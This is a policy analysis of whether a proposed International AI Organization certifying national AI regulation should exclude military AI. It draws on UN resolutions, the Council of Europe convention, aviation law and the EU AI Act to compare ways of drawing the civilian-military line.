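# Limiting an international AI organization to civilian AI

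## The proposed International AI Organization and its civilian limit

The International AI Organization (IAIO) is a proposed body that would set minimum standards for regulating artificial intelligence and certify the states that meet them. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), a group of twelve authors from universities, research institutes and Microsoft, proposed it in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their plan covers only civilian AI and excludes the systems that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services. A government turning the plan into a treaty would have to decide whether to keep that limit and how to word it.

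The argument for an international body is that AI crosses borders. People anywhere can use a model over the internet, and a thief can copy one exactly because a trained model is a digital file. States may also weaken their own rules to give their companies an advantage, which pressures other states to do the same. The authors focus on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to pose significant risks to public safety, but they think the same arrangements could serve other kinds of AI once states agree on what to require.

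### How certification would work

Most regulation would happen within each state. Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence that the IAIO could require certified states to operate.

One licence would cover the models themselves. A developer would need it to build or release any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Before training began, the developer would tell the national regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use, and the developer or an outside party would assess the risks. The regulator would need a technical way to check that the training ran on the declared hardware. It would also control access to the finished model and could order security measures against copying. The threshold would have to change over time, since better algorithms can produce more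 capable models with the same computation.

AI firms that train large models would need a licence of their own, which would depend on their security and their record of compliance. Data centres above a certain size would also need a licence, and the suggested threshold is 1,000 high-end chips. Data centre operators would account for the chips they buy, report customers who train frontier models, and refuse computing power to unlicensed firms and projects, so an unlicensed developer would struggle to find anywhere to train.

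The IAIO would check whether a state has written the standards into law and can enforce them, and would leave the companies to their national regulator. This approach, called jurisdictional certification, is meant partly to protect trade secrets. International inspectors with deep access to the leading laboratories could learn how to build the most advanced models and take that knowledge elsewhere, whereas using a national regulator would keep that knowledge in the country. A state too small or too poor to run its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms, but would still impose any penalties itself.

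Three existing bodies supply the pattern:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well states oversee aviation safety, and the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards.
- The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states against its shipping standards, and ports elsewhere can detain or turn away the ships of a state that fails to comply.
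- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) examines whether states have effective laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, and puts the weak performers on a "grey" or "black" list.

In aviation and shipping, an international body judges whether states meet its standards, and individual states penalize those that don't. The IAIO would work the same way, with trade restrictions as the penalty. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export AI chips, models and other inputs to those states. The paper acknowledges that customs controls work less well on software than on physical goods, and that export control systems would have to develop further to handle it.

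A stricter version would make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. International agreements are often hard to enforce because punishing a violator is burdensome and each state would rather leave it to the others. If every certified state already has the restrictions in its domestic law, punishment happens by default, and states that want to avoid it have to organise. This version would be harder to launch because the founding states must commit to more. The departure of one very large market could also set off a chain of exits or force the remaining states back to the weaker version.

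The proposal assumes that the leading AI states will regulate at home. In 2023 its authors expected these states to develop licensing and liability systems within a few years. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, instead describes a shift toward deregulation in US federal policy.

### The civilian limit and the reasons for it

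Trager and colleagues treat AI as civilian unless it is "built under the direct authority of the state" for a sensitive purpose, and they give armed forces and intelligence agencies as examples. A government weather model would therefore count as civilian. A company's model that an army later adopts is harder to classify, because Trager and colleagues also write that the distinction depends on the context in which the technology is used.

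The proposal gives three reasons for starting with civilian AI. Private firms lead AI development, so the most advanced systems appear first in the civilian sector. Some civilian rules look feasible now because governments are already discussing domestic regulation and other industries offer working models. Arms control is slow and difficult and often fails, so the proposal does not make civilian rules wait for it.

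These are reasons to start with civilian AI, but the authors consider military AI the larger problem. Militaries control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, and competition between them can be fiercer than competition between firms, which may tempt a state that has fallen behind to cut corners on safety. The authors call regulation of military AI urgent and want governments to pursue it in parallel. They say it may end up under "very different agreements", and hope that experience with civilian rules will help.

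*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan, gives a different reason for the exclusion. In a footnote, Trager, Kreps and Harack write that they leave out military and intelligence systems because they expect them to need a distinct regulatory approach. The two explanations imply different treaty terms. If civilian AI merely comes first, the limit should carry a review date. If military AI needs another kind of regulation altogether, the limit can be permanent, but it then depends on somebody negotiating a separate agreement for military AI.

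Trager and colleagues rely on market access to draw states into the IAIO. A state that wants to sell AI products to certified countries, or buy chips from them, has to obtain a certificate. They suggest that a few major players could found the organization and that the founders' trade rules would then give others an incentive to join. Poorer states would have the IAIO's monitoring service to keep their costs down, and Trager and colleagues want the IAIO or a separate body to share safe AI technology and its benefits widely. A treaty that leaves armies alone may also be easier for governments to sign, but wider membership is not among the three reasons given for the civilian limit. It is at most an inference from their remark that existing models of civilian regulation appear compatible with states' interests.

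### Do private firms still lead?

The first reason is the easiest to check because it is a claim about who builds and pays for AI. Trager and colleagues contrast AI with nuclear weapons and the internet, which both began in state programmes. They note that private industry produced the overwhelming majority of cutting-edge models in 2022, and they cite an estimate that the US government invested about $3 billion in AI that year, while US firms invested about $47 billion. They qualify the claim by saying that the private sector appears to dominate "at least for now".

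The gap has grown since. Stanford HAI puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. Its latest figure for US government spending, which covers grants, contracts and similar agreements, is about $5.9 billion for 2024. The government series has changed since the 2023 paper and now puts 2022 spending at about $4.0 billion. On the current series, the ratio of private investment to government spending has risen from about twelve to one in 2022 to nearly fifty to one, though the latest ratio compares 2025 investment with 2024 spending.

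Model counts show the same pattern as the financial figures. Of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, industry produced 87, universities produced one, and collaborations and other organisations produced the rest. The research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand, and the list would not include a secret military model.

However, the spending comparison is a poor guide to how much armed forces are doing with AI, because little of the $5.9 billion is military. The Defense Department's share of the grants and contracts together is around $0.7 billion. Grants account for about $5.05 billion of the total, and roughly four-fifths of the grant money came from the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation. The ratio therefore mostly compares private capital with public money for medicine and science. The original figures have the same problem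 if their make-up was similar.

Contract records suggest a larger role for defence. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, examined 1,743 US federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. The government had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, and their potential value was $91.8 billion, up from $4.6 billion in the previous batch. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of that potential value, which is a ceiling that agencies may never come close to spending. Even if they spent all of it, the total would be less than a third of what private investors put into US AI in 2025 alone, so private money would still lead.

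The contracts do weaken the inference from "private" to "civilian". The Defense Department is buying from companies, and Denford and colleagues find that large, established vendors now dominate the market. Some defence contractors work directly with the developers of frontier models. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists Anduril's partnership with OpenAI, Palantir's with Microsoft and Lockheed Martin's with Meta. A developer's relationship with the government can also break down publicly. Early in 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to let the government use its tools for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Denford and colleagues report that the defense secretary then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which effectively ended its work across the federal government.

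Private companies' lead in developing frontier models is a good reason to regulate them, and a better one than it was in 2023. It is a much weaker reason to exempt their work for defence ministries. In 2023 a reader could treat these as nearly the same point, but the same companies now supply both civilian and military customers, so a drafter has to argue for the exemption separately.

The figures are also mostly American. China released 30 notable models in 2025, second to 50 from the United States, and the boundary between state and private money is less clear in China. Stanford HAI warns that private investment figures probably understate China's total, because state-backed investment funds, known as government guidance funds, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. This funding does not make the firms military, but it means that comparing private with government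 spending, which works tolerably well for the United States, cannot establish who leads AI development in China, the other country whose participation matters most.

### Later work by the authors

The civilian limit remained at first. Harack's (2024) slides from March 2024, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, still recommended civilian AI as a major focus because it "appears to be in the lead".

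Trager's next work on the subject, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024), deals more directly with military uses. Emery-Xu and colleagues begin with the idea that new technologies with military applications may require new forms of governance, and they expect advanced AI to be substantially dual-use, meaning useful for both civilian and military purposes. They compare a regime that stops the technology from spreading, a regime in which states verify each other's compliance, and an international monopoly. They conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible for AI.

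The largest change came in July 2025. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), which shares four of the twelve original authors, assumes that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI and that future treaties might have to govern even very sensitive uses in detail. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, so that the paper's methods will hold up in hard cases, and is not a recommendation to bring militaries into the IAIO. Still, the analysis no longer starts from the civilian limit.

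The authors find that, without the civilian limit, the prospects for verification depend on whether rules cover computation in data centres or AI-enabled weapons. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rate the prospects as "very limited" now and "limited" after the same effort, because weapons move around and states guard them closely.

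The method for data centres depends on cryptographic commitments, short strings that identify a piece of data without revealing it. Hardware in one state's data centre would produce these strings for the code and data it handles. Later, the state would submit the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and inspected. Software there would confirm that the data match the strings and test whether the computation obeyed the rules, and the other side would learn only the result. Harack and colleagues also propose research into data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could verify and monitor even after a military had moved them to undisclosed locations. If that worked, a treaty could cover a military model while it trains or runs in a data centre, but not once it was on board a drone.

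## Deciding whether to leave military AI out

More states might join a treaty that exempts military AI, and they might agree on it sooner. However, the treaty would not cover AI that states build for war or espionage. Several international agreements on AI already exclude military uses. Their history provides some evidence about both benefits, although none of them requires as much of states as the IAIO would.

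### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies to deal with AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who summarise research on the technology's opportunities and risks each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups. Neither can make rules. Their founding text is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also known as resolution 79/325. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, and the exclusion of military AI grew firmer as the drafts went on:

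- In the General Assembly's second revision, the words "non-military domain" describe only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states had decided to create both bodies.
- In the third revision, the limit applies to the resolution itself, which "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes.
- In the fourth revision, "limited to" replaces "focuses on", and the limit extends to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue.
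- The final text keeps the fourth revision's wording almost unchanged.

An expert panel that focuses on civilian AI can still discuss an army's use of a commercial model where that use affects the risks, but a panel whose activities "do not refer to" military AI arguably cannot. However, the drafters put this limit in the preamble. The operative paragraph that sets the Panel's task covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI without repeating the limit, so the experts may have some room to interpret how far it applies.

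The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to its record. The United States did not ask for one, although it demanded a recorded vote on another resolution at the same meeting. This is consistent with the idea that a firm military exclusion makes agreement easier, but between the second and third revisions the drafters also added balanced geographic representation, a limit on members of the same nationality, and more on helping developing countries build their AI capacity.

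The public statements point to these other issues. The United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, records Iraq speaking for the developing countries about capacity-building and fair inclusion, and Denmark speaking for the European Union about scientific independence. It records no remark on the military limit. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the Panel's independence from governments was contentious.

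The United States did not acquiesce for long. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that the United States rejected the Dialogue in the Security Council in September 2025 and stayed away from its launch the next day. On 12 February 2026 it forced a recorded vote on the appointment of the Panel's members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate invoked sovereignty and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The military exclusion was in place throughout, but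 it did not address that objection.

Two months earlier, the Assembly had voted on two resolutions about military AI, which allows a rough comparison. In the table, "not opposed" means a state neither voted against nor abstained.

| Assembly vote | For / against / abstaining | United States | Russia | Israel | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 / 6 / 7 | Against | Against | Against | Abstained |
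| Military AI in general, December 2025 | 167 / 5 / 5 | Against | Against | Against | Not opposed |
| Members of the civilian Panel, February 2026 | 117 / 2 / 2 | Against | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed |

The United States opposed both military resolutions and the Panel, so whether the scope was civilian or military made no visible difference to its position. Russia and Israel opposed both military resolutions but not the Panel, and Israel joined a statement by the European Union and others welcoming it. This suggests that some military powers accept international work on AI only when it excludes their armed forces, but the evidence is weak because the resolutions differed in more than scope. Most states did not object to the military subject. Both military resolutions received more votes in favour than the Panel's members did, although 72 of the UN's 193 member states cast no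 vote on the Panel.

### Where a dual-use model falls

The Assembly had already adopted a resolution with the opposite limit. Resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), "does not cover" AI in the civilian domain. It was the Assembly's first resolution on military AI, according to the UN disarmament office's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. States had previously discussed the subject in smaller groups outside the UN. Bruun and colleagues see a clear separation within the UN between military and civilian AI, but neither resolution defines its domain, and many models are used in both.

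Suppose that a company trains a general-purpose model for the public and later licenses it to an army. The public's use of the model falls under the Panel and the Dialogue, and the army's use falls under the military discussions. The training is harder to classify because Resolution 79/239 applies to the "whole life cycle" of AI capabilities used in the military domain, including design, development, testing and sale. Once the army adopts the model, the resolution also covers the original training, which the Panel may study too because the public uses the same model. If the army never adopts it, the training is a purely civilian matter. The model's legal position therefore depends on whether an army adopts it, which may happen long after the developer has made the main safety decisions.

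If the wording is read more narrowly, each forum could leave the training to the other, and nobody would examine it. That would do limited harm here because neither resolution imposes duties on developers. In a treaty with licences and trade restrictions, the same wording would leave companies and regulators unsure which rules applied.

### The Council of Europe's convention

A binding treaty is a better test of membership than a resolution. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. This framework convention aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy, and it entirely excludes national defence from its scope. A separate clause lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with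 international law and respect its democratic institutions.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a commentary on an international law blog, criticises the security clause as a "blanket exemption". According to the convention's explanatory report, the clause applies regardless of what type of entity carries out the security activity, so it could cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence agency.

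By October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, to enter into force.

How good this turnout is depends on who could have signed. The Council of Europe lists 57 states that took part in the drafting: its 46 members, five observers and six others. Of these, 27 belong to the EU and have not signed individually. Of the remaining 30, 20 have signed, while Australia and Mexico are among those that have not. China has not signed either, but this is not evidence about the exemption, because China was not eligible. Only member states, non-members that helped to draft the text and the EU may sign. Other states can join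 only after the convention enters into force, by an invitation that requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

The United States signed on the first day and has not ratified. Seventeen months later it voted against the members of the UN Panel, although both agreements exclude military AI. A change of government is a likelier explanation for this shift than anything in the texts. Bruun and colleagues think the change of government probably also helps explain why the United States voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against its successor in 2025.

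These cases show that a military exemption is not enough to secure American support or quick ratification. They cannot show how many states would have refused to join without the exemption, because nobody offered the same agreement with military AI included. Cost, distrust of the institution and domestic politics also affect who joins. The cases also involve lighter commitments, such as accepting an expert panel or signing a convention without ratifying it, whereas IAIO members would have to let outsiders judge their regulators.

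### Whether demanding treaties lose members

Comparing many treaties can separate the effects of different clauses better than comparing two or three can. In 2013 the political scientist Thomas Bernauer and three colleagues compared more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a "depth versus participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* They found that treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer members. Monitoring and enforcement clauses had no such effect, and treaties that offered assistance or a procedure for settling disputes attracted more members.

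The study is moderately encouraging for the IAIO, which would combine monitoring with help for poorer states, though the IAIO's licensing thresholds are the kind of specific obligation that seems to deter states from joining. The study is less useful on the military question because environmental treaties seldom require governments to expose secret weapons programmes. Inspections that don't deter states from joining a pollution treaty might still deter a great power from joining a treaty that covers its military data centres.

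### How slowly military rules come

The claim that military rules take a long time has stronger support. States have spent about 13 years discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and a group of government experts has led them since 2017.

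In 2025 the experts met for ten days and still disagreed about what they were trying to regulate. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most states wanted to remove it, partly because it might create a loophole for weapons that only injure people or damage objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only systems that identify, select and engage a target, while most others thought "identify" might narrow the description too far. Bruun and colleagues trace these technical disputes to states' interests in how much a future agreement would cover.

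On 21 November 2026, states at the UN talks agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had unsuccessfully proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook.

Some of the delay in the weapons talks comes from procedure. The weapons convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision, whereas the General Assembly can pass a resolution over the objections of a few military powers. Civilian treaties also take years. The Council of Europe began work on its convention in 2019, took five years to produce a text and is still waiting for it to enter into force. The UN Panel went from decision to appointed members in about 17 months, but it cannot regulate anyone. Civilian rules seem to come faster, but by less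 than comparing the Panel with the weapons talks would suggest.

The delay to the IAIO would depend on which states founded it. A small group of willing states could write a treaty without waiting for global consensus. But Trager and colleagues want a few major players to start the organization, and the major players in AI include the states that have been most protective of their military freedom. Adding military AI would give those states a reason to hold up the civilian rules as well.

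Other UN work on military AI has moved more quickly and asks less of governments. Under resolution 79/239, Secretary-General António Guterres collected views from 31 member states and, in a June 2025 report, recommended a dedicated process on military AI. In December the General Assembly agreed to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

In October 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced a forum on military AI and plans for voluntary industry guidelines. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the institute's head, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. The forum belongs to a new UNIDIR centre with funding from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The United States and Russia had voted against the resolution that set up the Geneva exchanges, but they may find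 a research centre easier to accept than a process that could lead to obligations.

### The case for covering military AI

The most direct objection to exempting military AI is that it leaves out the most dangerous users. Trager and colleagues consider military AI the larger problem. In resolution 79/239, the Assembly listed an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and the spread of capabilities to armed groups among the possible consequences of military AI. A state could meet every IAIO standard while its army trained a model more capable and less carefully tested than any its companies could lawfully build. Thieves could steal that model, or its operators could lose control of it, just as they could with a civilian one.

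An exemption could also undermine the rules for companies. Suppose two rival states join the IAIO. Each enforces the licensing rules on its own firms, but neither can see what AI the other's military is training. If one government suspects that its rival is pressing ahead with military AI, it may think that the time its own firms spend on compliance is putting it behind. It then has a reason to weaken its civilian rules or leave the IAIO. Covering both civilian and military AI, with reliable verification, would reduce that suspicion.

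The strength of this argument depends on what the treaty requires. Most of the standards that Trager and colleagues sketch concern security, risk assessment and record-keeping. These benefit a government whatever its rivals do, because a stolen or poorly tested model can harm its own citizens. But a state that obeys a cap on AI capabilities gives up an advantage, and one exempt laboratory could produce the system that the cap was meant to prevent.

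The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is designed around such a cap. In that 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. Under Article I of *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, each state promises not to develop superintelligence "by any means", which covers its own projects, and to prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from doing so. Neither the ban nor the definitions in Article II distinguish between civilian and military AI.

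The draft treaty bases its rules on computing power rather than on who owns a system. It would require monitoring of any cluster of AI chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI processor, with no exemption in that definition for defence ministries. Development that exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. Article I does not ban military AI as such, so an army could use weaker systems without breaching it. The ban depends on how dangerous the technology is and leaves the conduct of war to other law.

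Such a broad treaty would require major concessions from the great powers. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat on the new agency's 15-member council, but a majority could approve a challenge inspection, and no member would have a veto. The treaty would put heavy pressure on states to join by denying non-members the AI chips and manufacturing capacity that could lead to superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a similar agreement and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. The draft shows that a treaty can be worded to bind states' own projects, but not that states would sign it.

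### Leaving military AI to a later agreement

Defenders of the exemption can reply that military rules may follow separately. Nuclear law developed in stages, as the draft treaty's annotations point out. States agreed the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty on strategic arms in 1991. The drafters also expect that, in practice, several treaties would together cover what their single text covers. Waiting could also make military rules easier to check, since Harack and colleagues estimated that verifying computation in data centres would take about five years of serious effort.

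The nuclear example also shows how long the wait can be, since 35 years passed between the first of those agreements and the last. The UN already has a parallel track for military AI, but it has not yet produced a rule. The reply is therefore reasonable for safety standards that are useful by themselves, but much weaker for a cap that works only if every major developer obeys it.

Drafters can at least avoid making a temporary exemption permanent by accident. Resolution 79/325 lets the General Assembly reconsider the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue in a review at its eighty-second session, which begins in 2027. The Council of Europe's convention is harder to change. Its preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues, but an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a single government could keep national defence out indefinitely. An IAIO treaty with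 a temporary exemption would need a fixed review date and a voting rule that prevents any single state from blocking an amendment.

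## Drawing the line between civilian and military AI

A treaty that exempts military AI needs a test for deciding which systems are exempt. Drafters have four main options:

- Who builds the system: a model is military if the armed forces develop it or direct its development.
- Who uses it: a model is military while a defence ministry operates it, even if it only processes the payroll.
- What people use it for: a model is military when it helps to select targets or analyse intelligence, whoever operates it.
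- How capable it is: the rules apply to every model above a certain level of capability, so nobody has to decide whether it is civilian or military.

Trager and colleagues use two of these tests in the same paper. Their definition depends mainly on who builds a system, since it exempts only AI built under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes. In their introduction, they distinguish civilian from military AI by the "application context of the technology", which is a test of use. The two tests give different results when an army uses a company's chatbot to choose targets. The chatbot is civilian under the definition because a company built it, but this use is military under the test in the introduction.

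The IAIO's standards could require a developer to get a licence from its national regulator before training a model. Nobody has used the model at that point, so a test based on use would have to rely on the developer's stated plans. A test based on who builds the model can be applied before training, but it doesn't account for where the model goes afterwards. A test based on use is also hard to apply by technical means. Trager and colleagues note that a legitimate security firm might use AI to look for weaknesses in software, and that the same search by someone else could be misuse. A regulator therefore has to know who the user is and what they intend, which it can't learn by inspecting the model.

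### Aircraft in military service

International aviation law has classified aircraft by their use since 1944. The Chicago Convention, the treaty that established ICAO, applies only to civil aircraft. Article 3 classes aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" as state aircraft (United Nations Treaty Series, 1948). State aircraft may not fly over or land in another country without its permission. The convention's safety rules don't apply to them, but governments must have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they regulate their own state aircraft.

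Governments had already tried other tests, according to ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994). Under the Paris Convention of 1919, an aircraft was military if a person in military service was assigned to command it. The peace treaties after the First World War barred Germany from having an air force, so the Allies wanted rules for telling military aircraft from civil ones. Their expert commission replied that this was impossible. The Allies insisted, and in 1922 the commission produced the Nine Rules, which relied on technical criteria such as engine size, speed and useful load. Many civil aircraft turned out to meet the criteria, and the Allies later abandoned the rules.

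The Nine Rules are a warning against using capability to identify military systems. This warning applies less to a treaty that regulates every system above a threshold, because such a treaty doesn't infer a system's purpose from its capability.

The drafters of Article 3 chose vague language on purpose. The chairman of the drafting committee wrote in 1949 that an aircraft's status depends on whether that particular aircraft is actually in one of the three services at a particular time. ICAO's secretariat suggested deciding this from all the circumstances of a flight, and listed 11 factors, including the cargo, the passengers, the crew, the owner and the secrecy of the flight. No single factor is decisive, so carrying munitions, for instance, does not by itself make an aircraft a state aircraft.

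This flexibility allows governments to disagree afterwards about whether an aircraft was civil. In October 1985 US aircraft forced an EgyptAir flight to land in Sicily because the United States believed it carried people connected with the hijacking of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. The pilot considered it a civil charter flight, while the United States called it a state aircraft, citing its state purpose, its secrecy and the armed military personnel on board. Four months later Israeli fighters forced down a Libyan airliner carrying Syrian officials. Israel argued that it was a state aircraft, and Libya produced the airliner's civil registration and airworthiness certificates. ICAO's governing council condemned Israel, although several members doubted that the aircraft was civil.

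Vague wording is also hard to correct later. The international pilots' federation raised the problem at three ICAO assemblies between 1986 and 1992, and in 1989 states voted 25 to 21 against making it a priority for ICAO's lawyers. By 1993 an amendment would have needed ratification by 121 of the convention's 181 parties. ICAO's secretariat preferred an agreed interpretation of the existing text.

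Air traffic managers use a simpler working rule, described in *State Aircraft* (2022), an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary. They treat any aircraft on a military register as a state aircraft, along with civil-registered aircraft in military, customs or police service. An AI treaty could copy this rule by asking each government to keep a register of its military models and classifying all other models by how they are actually used. Governments might refuse to show the register to outsiders, but a national regulator could hold it.

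### Exclusively military purposes

The European Union's 2024 AI Act draws the line by purpose. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone markets, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. The words "in so far" mean that the same system can be exempt in one use and covered in another.

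The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, part of the explanatory preamble that guides courts in reading the law, deals with systems that cross the line:

- If a military system moves to civilian, humanitarian or police use, even temporarily, the Act applies. Whoever uses it for the new purpose has to make sure that it complies.
- If a provider sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the system has to comply, but armed forces can still use it for military purposes outside the Act.
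- If armed forces adopt a civilian system, with or without modifying it, their military use is exempt.

The word "exclusively" therefore widens the Act's reach, because a provider that sells to even one civilian customer comes under it. Police use also counts as civilian under the Act, whereas the Chicago Convention puts police aircraft in the same category as military ones. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the exclusion refers to AI systems, and that the Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. A company that offers such a model to the public can't escape those duties by also selling it to an army.

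The hardest boundary in practice may be between national security, which the EU's AI Act exempts, and public security, which it doesn't. Vogiatzoglou (2024) explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the EU Court of Justice defines the two in similar terms. The court treats a threat to national security as more serious and specific, and a threat to public security as general and permanent. When a developer puts a product on sale, it can't know which kind of threat a customer will use it against. The court also held in 2020 that the national security exception covers only purely governmental activity, so the Act's extension of it to private firms may not survive a legal challenge.

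Vogiatzoglou concludes that suppliers who serve both markets will have to develop two versions of their systems, one compliant and one exempt, and doubts that the exempt version would be profitable. The recital doesn't seem to require two versions, since a supplier could sell the compliant one to everybody. A second version makes sense only if the military customer wants something the Act restricts.

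### Four systems under four tests

The table applies these tests to four systems. The Chicago Convention is about aircraft, so its column shows the result if an AI treaty used its wording. "Covered" means the civilian rules apply. The defence ministry is assumed to use the models only for military tasks, and the state laboratory in the last row builds its model for the army.

| System | IAIO definition | Application test | Chicago Convention's wording | EU AI Act |
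|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's model, licensed to a defence ministry | Covered | Public use covered, ministry's use exempt | Public use covered, ministry's use exempt | Company's product covered, ministry's use exempt |
| The same model, adapted by the ministry on a classified network | Unclear: exempt if adapting counts as building | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| A model that a contractor trains for the military | Unclear: depends on "direct authority" | Exempt | Exempt in service, unclear during training | Exempt if the purpose is exclusively military |
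| A state laboratory's model, later released to the public | Exempt even after release | Exempt, then covered | Exempt, then covered | Exempt, then covered |

The IAIO definition could cover much more than the other tests. In the case of the licensed model, a literal reading would give the civilian regulator authority over a copy that an army uses for targeting, and defence ministries would probably object. The other tests exempt that use, but the company would still have to meet civilian standards for the version it sells to the public, so the army would be buying a model that had passed civilian checks. Trager and colleagues expect this kind of indirect benefit because most military technology depends on civilian technology and supply chains.

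The definition works worst for the state laboratory's model because it depends on the model's origin, so the model would stay exempt even after millions of people had started using it. The EU's approach is better, but it makes whoever uses the system responsible for compliance. That is a poor fit for a public release, since the users may be individuals who know nothing about how the laboratory trained the model. A treaty could instead require the agency that releases the model to obtain approval first, because the agency can't recall copies of the model's weights (the numerical values that make it work) once it has published them.

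The contractor's model is hard to classify because "direct authority" could mean a military chain of command or merely a contract. The private companies that lead AI development also work for defence ministries, so the ambiguity could affect some of the most advanced models. A drafter could settle this by stating that a contract alone does not make a project exempt. The drafter would also need a similar rule for the adapted model, stating how much further training makes it a new model.

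A treaty could use different tests for different activities. It could require any company that trains a model above the threshold to hold a licence, whoever the customer is, and exempt what the armed forces do with the finished model. Models that a state trains in its own military laboratories would remain exempt until somebody releases them or puts them to civilian use. This would remove most of the uncertainty in the table but bring some defence contractors under civilian regulators, which their governments may not accept.

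### Whether the two can be told apart

Even a well-drafted test is of little use if officials can't tell which side of the line a system is on. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They asked how easily an observer can distinguish each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into armed forces and the civilian economy.

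These properties create different problems for an arms control agreement. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect cheating. If a technology is widely used, closer access is likely to expose unrelated secrets. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so states have been able to accept intrusive inspections. Ships are widely used, but warships look different from merchant ships, so inspectors need less access. Vaynman and Volpe place technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used in a "dead zone", and found that agreements had failed to emerge for almost all of them, including drones and cyber weapons.

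The civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI appear hard to tell apart. To judge whether a technology's uses are distinguishable, Vaynman and Volpe consider its physical properties, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to another. An AI model is a digital file with no outward sign of its purpose. Companies and armies can train models on the same chips by the same methods, and a ministry can turn a civilian model to military work by giving it new instructions or data. Deployment offers the best clues, since a model on a classified network or inside a missile is probably military. But AI is also spreading through logistics, office work, intelligence and weapons, so an inspector looking for one forbidden use could learn about many other uses. Specialised AI is easier to classify, because software that only guides a particular missile has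 few other uses.

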